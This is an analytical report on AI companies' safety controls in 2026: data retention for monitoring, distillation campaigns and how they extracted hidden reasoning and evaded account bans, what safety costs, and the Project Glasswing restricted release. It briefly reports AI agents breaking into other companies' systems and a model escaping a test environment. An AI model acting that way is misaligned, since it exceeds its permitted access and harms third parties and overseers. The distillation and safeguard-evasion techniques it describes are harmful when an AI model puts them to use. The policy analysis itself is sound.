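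Anthropic gave up the most during the transition. Its August risk report had called storage "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". About three weeks later, Anthropic exempted eligible customers from storage, and the replacement didn't reach public beta for another 12 weeks. During that time, Anthropic had no stored record of these customers' Fable traffic to search. It may have judged the risk low because a large regulated company is unlikely to be a front for hackers, but thieves have good reason to target large companies, and stolen credentials were one of Anthropic's own reasons for storing data.

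Two arguments support accepting some of this loss. First, the temporary exemption didn't cover Mythos, which has fewer restrictions. Second, the June rule couldn't detect anything at companies that refused to use Fable because of the rule. If the new system persuades those companies to accept monitoring, Anthropic will be able to look for patterns in traffic it would otherwise never have seen. Some of those companies would have used older models with zero retention instead, although those models are also less dangerous.

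Customers don't have complete privacy either. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that even when employees are kept from reading data, the company's software has to decrypt it to scan it. In August, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published an independent audit or the exact criteria for flagging an exchange. OpenAI has since published a technical white paper, but customers still have to trust that the software reports only what the company says it reports.

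An audit could settle much of that. To judge how much storing data improves safety, outsiders would need to know how many attacks Anthropic found in stored records after its live classifiers had missed them, and how far back it had to look. If most of those attacks took place no more than a day or two before Anthropic found them, it could store data for much less than 30 days and still catch most of them.

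## Do intellectual property controls protect the public or the company?

AI companies worry about customers who copy their models, even if those customers never ask about hacking or biology. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. Any business might write that prompt, but when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, Anthropic concludes that somebody is collecting material to train a rival model.

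AI companies object that this misuses their property and endangers the public, since the rival may release a model with similar abilities but without similar safeguards. Both objections can be right. A company's motive matters mainly because it helps predict what the company will do when its interests conflict with the public's.

### Stealing a model or imitating it

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model, without the separate classifiers that restrict a version such as Fable.

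Distillation produces an imperfect copy, but it doesn't require breaking into the company's servers. It usually goes like this:

1. The copier collects or writes thousands of tasks that use the ability it wants, such as repairing software.
2. It sends them to the stronger model, the "teacher", and saves the answers, with the reasoning behind them if possible.
3. It throws out bad answers and tidies the rest, sometimes using the teacher for this as well.
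4. It trains a weaker model, the "student", on the saved answers. Training adjusts the student's weights so that it becomes more likely to answer as the teacher did.
5. It may then let the student try new tasks and reward it when the teacher grades its work highly.

AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

The student doesn't inherit the teacher's classifiers, because they are not part of the answers. It could learn the teacher's habit of refusing dangerous requests, but only if the copier keeps some refusals in the training data, which a copier looking for useful answers has little reason to do. The copier can add its own safeguards, but users can remove them if it publishes the weights.

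Training a model on another model's harmless answers may also give it dangerous abilities. According to *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's own research found that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even if the exchanges it was trained on contained little about either. Anthropic's explanation is that general reasoning improves performance on nearly every task. Much of the public safety argument depends on this finding, but Anthropic does not describe the experiment.

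### The campaigns Anthropic reported

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil Claude. In June, it told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September, it had attributed further campaigns to seven companies.

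| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
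| SenseTime | – | No figure; bought saved conversations |

These numbers measure traffic, not how much ability anyone copied. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed Claude's answers back, so part of their traffic was ordinary work. This harmed the customers directly, and one who thought they were using DeepSeek exposed working passwords for a Russian government database.

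Anthropic says it linked the February campaigns to specific companies through internet addresses, account data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and in some cases confirmation from other firms. In June, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, complained in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that Anthropic had disclosed too little for people to fully believe its claims.

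OpenAI and the US government have made similar accusations. On 12 February, 11 days before Anthropic's first announcement, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models, TechInformed reports. In an advisory published in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of their strategy.

That advisory supports the general accusation better than it supports the specific claims. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, months before OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August. (DeepSeek could have used it for a later version of V3.) They also count gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI published that model's weights for anyone to download.

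Chen and Zhang (2026) reported the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article for the Chinese newspaper Global Times. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment at the time. They quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, who said that distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". Three months later, Anthropic accused SenseTime too. Tian is right that the technique is ordinary, but his argument doesn't address the charge of fake identities and stolen credit cards.

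### Contracts that forbid training a rival

Anthropic's terms of service prohibit customers from using Claude to develop competing models. The ban deters companies with a reputation to protect, which are also the most likely to add their own safeguards. It does little to stop a laboratory that signs up under false names. Anthropic can close the accounts, but if the laboratory is foreign, suing it would be slow and might recover nothing.

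The ban also affects honest developers. A start-up that wants to train a small model on Claude's answers has to judge whether Anthropic would call the result a competitor. Fortune (2026) asked where illicit copying ends and "industry standard practice" begins. Lambert had little sympathy for US companies seeking government action against laboratories that pay for the service and use it as intended.

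The newsletter The Batch objected to the restriction on competition grounds in *Behold Mythos!*, comparing it to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to build competing programs. Competition law generally lets a company choose its customers unless it dominates a market or agrees with rivals to exclude someone. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete for much of the same business, so it would be hard to show that any one of them dominates. The objection would be stronger if every leading seller imposed the same ban, because a new developer would then have no other leading seller to turn to.

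Cooperation between the companies needs care for the same reason. Anthropic shares technical signs of distillation with other AI companies. The companies can easily defend sharing details of a fraudulent account, but they would find it much harder to defend sharing a list of start-ups to refuse as customers.

### Hiding the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. People copying a model want this text because a new model trained on it can learn how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. Anthropic therefore shows a summary of Claude's reasoning and encrypts the original.

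One laboratory sent more than 12,000 test requests, each trying a different trick to extract Claude's original reasoning. Anthropic's defences stopped the vast majority, but the laboratory used the successful tricks in a larger campaign. Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way to recover reasoning that Anthropic had hidden. Fable 5.1 then added a protection called preserved thinking, which stops new API accounts from altering the conversation before Claude's reasoning.

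These controls also restrict honest customers. A developer whose software agent deleted the wrong file can read only a summary of the agent's reasoning, and new customers have less freedom to edit a conversation. Hiding the reasoning also makes independent safety research harder, since a model's written reasoning can reveal that it is cheating or concealing something. A company could give vetted researchers the full text under a contract, which would expose far less of it than showing it to everyone.

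Lambert suspects that companies can't completely stop these leaks without making their models less intelligent. If so, a company has to accept some copying to keep its product attractive. He argues that researchers would be more sympathetic to Anthropic if it admitted this.

### Finding the accounts

Copiers usually reach Claude through resellers that run thousands of accounts. Anthropic looks for accounts that share payment methods, send similar requests or become active at the same time. It then tries to identify the organisation behind them, so it can act against the whole group.

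Some groups are much easier to spot than others. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests over ten days through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day, so any one of its accounts could easily pass for an ordinary customer's.

Closing accounts may not end a copying campaign. After Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. Anthropic can also demand proof of identity from suspicious accounts, which makes them harder to replace but burdens honest users flagged by mistake. It has also tightened checks on students, start-ups and security researchers, because copiers often exploited the programmes meant for them.

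Account checks can't stop a laboratory that never uses Claude directly. SenseTime bought Claude conversations from data vendors, which had obtained them from services that ordinary people used to reach Claude. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this trade as harder to stop than direct copying.

The US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers. This could work well, because a copier would have to check the answers or risk training on errors. But an honest customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it.

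Anthropic had already tried something similar when it secretly limited Fable 5's help with building frontier models. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), it expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The AI policy analyst Dean Ball called the limit "shockingly hostile". Within two days Anthropic replaced it with a visible restriction that blocks the request or passes it to a weaker model. The agencies' proposal would recreate the same problem for anyone wrongly suspected of distillation.

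### What Fable's safeguards stopped

When Fable 5's distillation classifier flags a request, the copier still gets usable, though weaker, training material from the fallback model, Opus 4.8. The classifier also didn't keep every copier away from Fable 5. The US agencies say Moonshot extracted significant Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3.

The best evidence that Fable's safeguards can slow the spread of a dangerous ability comes from Zhipu's attempt to copy the model's hacking skills before releasing GLM 5.3. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up because the cyber safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they thought those had weaker safeguards. One company's protection therefore has limited value if a rival's comparable model is easier to copy. Blocking dangerous answers may also protect against distillation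 without any rule about competitors, since a copier can't collect answers that the model never gives.

Vetting may help as well. As of September, Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview.

### Banning customers by country or owner

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. It cites national security, and The Hacker News (2026) quotes its broader explanation, "legal, regulatory, and security risks". The ban on subsidiaries is meant to stop a Chinese company from buying access through an office in Singapore, for example.

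Anthropic can enforce the rule against a company that gives its real name and address. But most of the accounts Moonshot used appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a shell company, with no visible connection to itself, to resell American models and probably to collect its customers' conversations.

The ban also creates demand for such resellers. An honest programmer in Shanghai who wants Claude has to use one, and the reseller may save and sell the conversation. Anthropic acknowledges that services that bypass its restrictions have created a second market in conversations. So although the ban makes direct copying harder, it also helps produce some of the conversations used to copy Claude indirectly.

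The restriction still does more than protect sales, because Anthropic loses the business of every honest customer it excludes. Anthropic also says distillation weakens US export controls on advanced chips, because it lets Chinese laboratories gain abilities they would otherwise need more computing power to develop. This argument concerns national advantage as well as public safety, and people outside the United States may not consider the two the same.

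The government in Beijing has threatened "countermeasures" if Washington tries to constrain Chinese models, Martindale reports.

### Guarding the weights

Protecting the weights from theft has the clearest public benefit of these controls, and it barely affects ordinary customers, who never need to see the weights. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic admitted that a sophisticated, well-funded state attacker that made a determined attempt could have a "significant chance" of getting Mythos 5's unrestricted biology abilities, for instance by stealing the weights. Anthropic didn't think such attackers were making this a priority.

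Anthropic carefully vets biologists who want access to restricted abilities, but it concedes that a capable government might steal the same abilities. This gap is significant because Anthropic has moved protection against state theft from its own commitments to its recommendations for the whole industry.

Tighter security mainly burdens outside safety testers. Some tests only involve questioning the model, but others require access to its internal calculations, weights or training data. Hurel and colleagues, whose project Google supported, found that developers restrict this access for security reasons, which leaves testers without information they need. They recommend giving testers only the access each test requires, for a limited time. This would protect the weights better than open-ended access and allow more scrutiny than refusing access.

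### How to tell the motives apart

A company that wants to keep dangerous abilities from spreading should be willing to narrow its controls where there is no danger, while one protecting its market should want them as broad as possible.

The ban on training competitors covers a model that writes advertisements as well as one that finds software flaws. The campaigns Anthropic described focused on coding, using software tools and general reasoning, which are among the abilities customers pay most for. This breadth has a safety justification if Anthropic is right that reasoning copied from harmless answers improves dangerous skills, but otherwise much of the ban only protects revenue.

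An independent laboratory could check this with three copies of the same open-weight model. It would train one on Claude's answers about harmless subjects, train another on the same number of answers from a model anyone can download, and leave the third unchanged. It would then test all three on hacking and biology. If the copy trained on Claude's answers did much better than the other two, Anthropic's argument would be strong. If the two trained copies did equally well, withholding Claude's harmless answers would protect the public very little.

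The exemptions a company offers are also evidence of whom its controls protect. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it announced plans to let vetted users past the cyber and biology safeguards, but it announced no similar programme for distillation. A university might want to train a small model on Claude's answers to learn whether the copy keeps Claude's refusals. Anthropic could allow this if the university accepted a limit on the number of answers and promised not to publish the small model's weights. Such an exemption would threaten few sales, so refusing it would suggest the company cares more about control than safety.

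Anthropic says it worries about speeding up developers that lack "commensurate safeguards", but its terms make no exception for rivals with safeguards as strong as its own. It could license Claude's answers to any developer that agreed to outside testing and kept its weights private. Anthropic might reasonably reply that helping a careful rival still speeds up the race, but using Claude to build its next model raises the same concern.

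A company could also let its ban on training with a model's answers expire. Once people can download a model as capable as Opus 4.6, copying Opus 4.6 adds little danger, and the ban mainly protects Anthropic's prices. Dropping the ban for each model at that point would cost Anthropic some business, and would be good evidence that it had imposed the ban for the public's sake.

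## What do the restrictions cost, and who pays?

A filter or a late launch costs an AI company money, but customers and third parties also bear some of the burden. Anthropic and OpenAI have published only partial information about what safety costs them, so most of the totals below combine their finances with a few disclosures and some assumptions.

### How big are the businesses?

Anthropic told investors in October that its revenue from July to September was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026). The accounts it filed in November put the figure at $17.0 billion. Revenue grew 47% in the quarter, down from 144% in the previous quarter, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

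OpenAI is still privately held and files no such accounts, but The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) gives reported figures for the same three months.

| | Anthropic, April to June | Anthropic, July to September | OpenAI, July to September (reported) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating result | $0.97 billion profit | $0.57 billion loss | – |
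| Adjusted operating result | $2.2 billion profit | $2.5 billion profit | $10.9 billion loss |
| Adjusted margin | 19% | 15% | About −109% |

Anthropic's adjusted figures leave out stock-based pay and the cost of matching its employees' donations to charity. OpenAI may adjust its figures differently.

Anthropic spent about $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, or 58% of its revenue, according to Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026). The company blames its loss mainly on $5 billion of computing bought on short notice. Demand had exceeded its plans, and such purchases cost more than capacity booked 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Deutscher's *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (2026).

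At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, and its IPO raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). But it has also promised to spend $900.9 billion, mostly on computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of this is due within a year of September, slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. By the end of 2030, the bills average more than $100 billion a year. Anthropic could therefore afford to delay a model by a month, but not to stop growing for several years.

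### What is known about safety spending

| Safety cost | Best public figure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | More than 1,000 hours of outside attacks on Fable 5's safeguards | Hours disclosed; no figure in dollars |
| Running safeguards | About 20% more computing for the work that OpenAI's new monitoring covers | Disclosed |
| Running safeguards | Under 1% more computing for Anthropic's latest research classifier | Estimated from Anthropic's tests |
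| False positives | Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions, rightly or wrongly | Disclosed; no figure for what users lost |
| Lost sales | Many businesses declined Fable 5 over data storage | Reported, without a number |
| Delay | Two weeks without reinforcement learning on OpenAI's next models | Length disclosed; no figure in dollars |

OpenAI's new safety monitoring covers only its riskiest work and adds about 20% to the computing that work uses. The company hasn't said what share of its total computing goes to that work. If it were a tenth, the monitoring would add 2% to the total. OpenAI says it won't bill customers for the monitoring, according to Constantin's *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026).

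Other costs are newer, and no figures for them are public. In November OpenAI began letting four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a secure workspace on OpenAI's premises and discussions with employees, so the programme takes up staff time as well as money. Deutscher reports that Anthropic is considering whether to require human approval for some of the research tasks that its models now do automatically. That could slow the research a lot, because automation helps most when nobody has to wait for a person.

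There is no reliable current count of safety staff at either company. The best-known older figure comes from Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024), which reported that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left by August 2024. A new count would depend on who counts as safety staff. An engineer who stops a coding agent from deleting a customer's files makes the agent safer, but also easier to sell. Tech Brew reports that Altman told the New Yorker OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". A safety budget that includes safety-adjacent projects could vary enormously depending on which projects qualify.

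Grants are small compared with revenue. Anthropic's $35 million in credits for open-source security equals less than five hours of its third-quarter sales, and the credits cost Anthropic less than their face value. Its donation-matching programme came to about $2 billion in one quarter. Some of that may reach safety groups, but Anthropic reports it as a charitable expense, not as a safety budget.

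Outside ratings don't measure what OpenAI spends either. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) grades OpenAI on its 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It finds that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for non-profit control but not their intent, which is useful evidence about who runs the company.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, a commentary written at the time, doubted the research plan but called the pledge "a real and meaningful commitment of serious firepower".

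The team never got close to 20% of OpenAI's computing power, according to six people familiar with its work (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). Researchers could request extra capacity between OpenAI's quarterly computing budgets, but managers routinely turned down the team's requests. The team published one notable experiment, in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

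Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman came back. Five sources said the shortage then got worse because no one remaining on the team had enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the team had struggled from the start. Both leaders left in May 2024, and Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 members to other groups. OpenAI didn't answer Kahn's questions.

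The wording had allowed OpenAI to give the team much less than 20% of its computing. Suppose the company had 100 units of computing in July 2023 and doubled its capacity every year. The pledge covered 20% of what it had already secured, so it would stay at 20 units. If the team got 20 units every year, its share of OpenAI's computing would fall from 20% in the first year to 2.5% in the fourth. If the 20 units were a total spread evenly over four years, the team would get 5 a year, and its share would fall from 5% to about 0.6%.

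One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team which reading was right. OpenAI might even have meant 1% or 2% for three years and nearly everything in the fourth. A later New Yorker investigation found that the team had received only 1–2% of OpenAI's computing, according to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. OpenAI could perhaps have argued that this share fit such a schedule, but it closed the team after less than a year.

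Some members presumably carried on with similar research in their new groups. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said they wanted to concentrate on testing models under development. That could be a sensible change of method, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI refused the computing while the team still existed. Under a firmer pledge, the company would promise a share of each quarter's total computing, and an outsider would check it.

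### What does a week's delay cost?

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue comes to about $1.3 billion a week. If we assume a new model would raise that by 5%, each week of delay costs about $65 million in sales.

The lost profit is smaller than the lost revenue, because Anthropic would have had to pay for computing to serve those customers. If that cost 58% of the extra revenue, the company's average for all computing, Anthropic would lose about $27 million a week in profit. It might lose less when computing is scarce and it has to buy more at short-notice prices.

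A safety classifier also costs money every week. Anthropic's computing bill is about $760 million a week. If half of that is spent on answering customers and the rest on training and research, the latest research classifier would cost roughly $3 million a week, because it adds about 0.8% to the cost of answering customers. The first row of the table shows this case, and each other row changes one assumption.

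| Assumption | A week's delay | A week of the classifier | Delay ÷ classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $65 million | $3 million | 20 |
| New model raises revenue by 1% | $13 million | $3 million | 4 |
| New model raises revenue by 20% | $260 million | $3 million | 90 |
| All computing goes on answering customers | $65 million | $6 million | 10 |
| Older classifier, which adds 24% | $65 million | $90 million | 0.7 |

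Whether waiting is cheaper than running a classifier depends mostly on the classifier's design. Waiting a week would save a company money if it could then do without the older classifier for more than five days. With the newer one, a four-week delay costs more than running the classifier for a year. Fable's classifiers may need more computing than the research version because they cover more subjects, but the newer design's lower cost helps explain why Anthropic launched Fable 5 with broad blocks instead of waiting for precise ones.

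Wrongly blocked requests may cost Anthropic more than the computing does. If they reduced its revenue by only a quarter of 1%, it would lose another $3 million a week, as much as the classifier costs. Anthropic hasn't published how much it loses this way.

The $65 million estimate is also based on the assumption, held fixed in the table, that a week's delay loses only one week of extra sales. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, or about 3% a week. If a delay set all of that growth back by a week, Anthropic would earn about 3% less in every later week, or roughly $500 million a quarter at its present size. That could happen if each later model also arrived a week late, or if customers signed long contracts with a rival in the meantime, but not if customers simply waited. Customers' behavior during a delay therefore matters more than the size of the improvement, and a company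 could study that behavior in its own past launches.

Anthropic could afford even the higher estimate. Four weeks at $65 million a week comes to $260 million, less than 0.2% of what it had available in September. Competition has already cost it more in total. Nolan reports that lower prices and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or about $46 million a week.

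### Who pays?

**Shareholders** pay for testing, computing and delay, at least at first. They may care less about losing a week of sales than about the effect on the share price. When Anthropic's slower growth became known in October, the estimate of its value on prediction markets fell by about 4%, according to Mowshowitz. *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that the IPO valued the company at $1.5 trillion, 4% of which is $60 billion. The slower growth had several causes, and safety was only part of one of them. But a manager who expects investors to see a late launch as a sign of weakness has a much stronger reason to hurry than the loss of $65 million a week.

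At OpenAI, investors pay more of the cost. The company spent at least two dollars for every dollar it took in, so its sales didn't cover its existing bills, let alone extra monitoring. A promise not to bill customers is easier to keep while investors accept losses that large.

**Honest users** lose time to false positives, and the AI company bears only part of that loss. Suppose a security firm has ten testers, who each lose half an hour a day when Fable blocks their requests or passes them to a weaker model. If the firm bills $150 an hour per tester and works 250 days a year, it loses about $190,000 a year. If it spends $50,000 a year on Claude and cancels, Anthropic loses only the $50,000. So Anthropic has too little financial reason to make its filters precise, even if it watches its sales closely. Verification programmes reduce the loss, but applicants have to complete paperwork, meet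 security requirements and wait.

Customers who store their own records pay for the storage and for staff to respond to alerts. A small firm pays much more per request for this than a large bank does.

The public bears the consequences when a company skips a safeguard and somebody uses the model to do harm. The people harmed never agreed to the risk, and most will never find out that a cheaper filter or a shorter test contributed. Chakravorti objects that Anthropic's prospectus covers AI's risks to shareholders but not to everyone else. He keeps a register with the charity Oxfam that had 103 entries in October and identifies who was harmed by each risk. Many of the entries, such as a doctor whose skills declined through relying on software, have nothing to do with hacking or weapons, and restricted access wouldn't have prevented them.

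### The price of too little safety

After OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in July, those companies had to investigate and repair the damage. Nobody has published what that cost them. OpenAI lost time too. It halted training for two weeks, held its largest training run for longer, and took on permanent extra monitoring.

On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Foreseeability matters because courts are generally more willing to blame a company for harm it should have expected than for a freak accident. The case is less than three weeks old, so it's too early to say what OpenAI might have to pay.

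The worked example shows roughly how large the payment would need to be to change a company's behaviour. OpenAI takes in about $770 million a week, so if a new model would raise that by 5%, a week's delay costs it about $38 million. Suppose an extra week spent securing its test systems would have cut the chance of such an incident by 1 percentage point. On financial grounds alone, the delay is worth it only if OpenAI expects an incident to cost it at least $3.8 billion. If the week would have cut the chance by 10 points, the threshold falls to $380 million. The amount by which safety work reduces the risk therefore matters as much as the size of the penalty, and OpenAI can judge that reduction much better than a court can.

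On the same assumption, a two-week delay costs OpenAI about $77 million. The company stopped training for two weeks after the break-in anyway. Doing the work earlier might have cost about the same and avoided the lawsuit, although managers couldn't have been sure of that in June.

This case is unusually easy to trace, because OpenAI's own systems carried out the attack and the company admitted it. If a criminal uses a model to rob a business, the victim may never learn which model helped, and the harm also results from the criminal's own decision, not only the AI company's. A lawsuit also requires a victim, so a company that launches carelessly but happens to harm no one pays no damages.

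Being open about risks can also expose a company to liability. Within days of the break-in becoming public, safety experts were comparing it with OpenAI's own rules. Some thought the models might have reached a category defined in those rules as exceptionally dangerous, according to Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models* (2026). Critics would have had less to quote if the rules had been vaguer. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic warns investors its statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". A court could weaken the incentive to say less by treating silence about a known danger more harshly than a warning that the company then acted on.

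Chakravorti wants companies to file a "Public Risk Statement" alongside the prospectus. In it, they would state who checks an AI system's work, and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. A later victim could compare these specific statements with what the company did, which could make liability more predictable for victims and companies, though filing the document wouldn't by itself compensate anyone.

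### Has fast release paid for more safety?

According to Anthropic's commercial argument, safety spending will rise with revenue, and in dollars it very probably has. If Anthropic had spent a hypothetical 2% of its revenue on safety research in both quarters, the amount would have grown from $28 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $339 million a year later, without safety becoming a higher priority.

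The rest of the business has also grown. Anthropic's purchase commitments, for example, had reached about $314 billion by September, nearly six times their level nine months earlier, according to Deutscher. No published figure shows whether safety research has kept pace. It is also unclear from the prospectus how much Anthropic is willing to give up for safety. Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices there, which a company selling shares has an obvious reason to do.

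OpenAI's record is evidence against the simple version of the argument. It turned down its safety team's requests for computing power in 2023 and 2024, while ChatGPT was making it one of the fastest-growing companies in the world. It moved resources towards safety in August 2026 (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*), but this was after a model had escaped from a test environment, and the company was losing money at the time. That public failure seems to have done more to increase its safety budget than years of rising sales.

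Revenue may still have mattered indirectly, because investors would be unlikely to cover such losses for a company without customers. Anthropic may also behave differently from OpenAI. As a listed company, it now has to publish accounts every quarter, so it could easily also report the share of its computing that goes to safety research, using a fixed definition of what counts. If that share held steady or rose while revenue grew, Anthropic would have the best evidence yet for its reason for selling AI.

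## Did the restricted releases of 2026 buy time for defenders?

In April 2026 Anthropic let about 50 organisations use its best model, with free credits, to look for flaws in important software before the model went on sale to everyone. The idea was that defenders who got a dangerous ability before attackers did could repair software before anyone used that ability to attack it. Anthropic said in August that this had given defenders "a window of time".

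Restricted releases buy time only if the defenders' lead lasts long enough for them to find the flaws that matter, for somebody to repair those flaws, and for users to install the repairs. Access also must not leak to attackers in that time. The evidence looks much better for large companies that repair their own code than for the volunteers who maintain free software.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), listed eleven partners: Apple, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Amazon's cloud business, the equipment makers Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits.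 It also gave $4 million to open-source security, with $2.5 million going to two projects through the Linux Foundation and the rest to the Apache Software Foundation.

According to Anthropic, the model had found thousands of serious flaws within weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic didn't yet have safeguards that could stop attackers from using the model to find such flaws. It also expected similar models to spread soon, so withholding this one from everyone would have wasted defenders' head start.

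On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. A week later it put Fable 5 on general sale with its hacking abilities blocked. In August it announced a $35 million fund that offers credits to people who patch open-source software, automate that work, or redesign projects to resist whole classes of attack. In October it moved Glasswing's members into its verification programme and began offering free scans to open-source projects that ask for them.

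### Did defenders find the flaws that matter?

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), published on 22 May, reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the top two of the four usual grades. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

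By October the partners had counted at least 129,000 verified flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had added 5,500. Anthropic said that more than 33,000 of all these were serious, based on a survey of only some partners, and that it expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. Five times 33,000 is 165,000, which is more than all the flaws counted, so the overall total would also have to be well below the true number.

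Outsiders can check the open-source findings more easily. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) traced the OpenBSD fix to a change made in March and confirmed that the surrounding code was 27 years old. By May, reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had examined 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real, but only 62.4% to be high or critical.

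Maintainers of the affected software tended to rate its flaws as less severe than Claude did. Among flaws that both had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity grades, while maintainers put 51.3% there, according to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used data transfer tool, received five findings that Mythos had labelled as confirmed. After hours of checking, he was left with one low-severity vulnerability, according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026).

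In November, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from the vulnerability data company VulnCheck, linked 442 entries in the public CVE catalogue to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. Attackers had exploited only two of them. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, takes the low number as a sign that the flaws weren't very useful to attackers. But a successful head start for defenders would also produce a low number, because attackers can't exploit a flaw that has already been fixed. A fairer test would compare how often attackers exploited these flaws with how often they exploited equally severe ones that other people found in similar software.

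Defenders didn't always need Mythos Preview. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's code scanner used Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Mythos Preview had a much clearer advantage in turning flaws into working attacks. Willison quotes a test on known Firefox flaws in which Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Keeping Mythos Preview from attackers may therefore have mattered more than giving it to defenders.

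### From a finding to a repair

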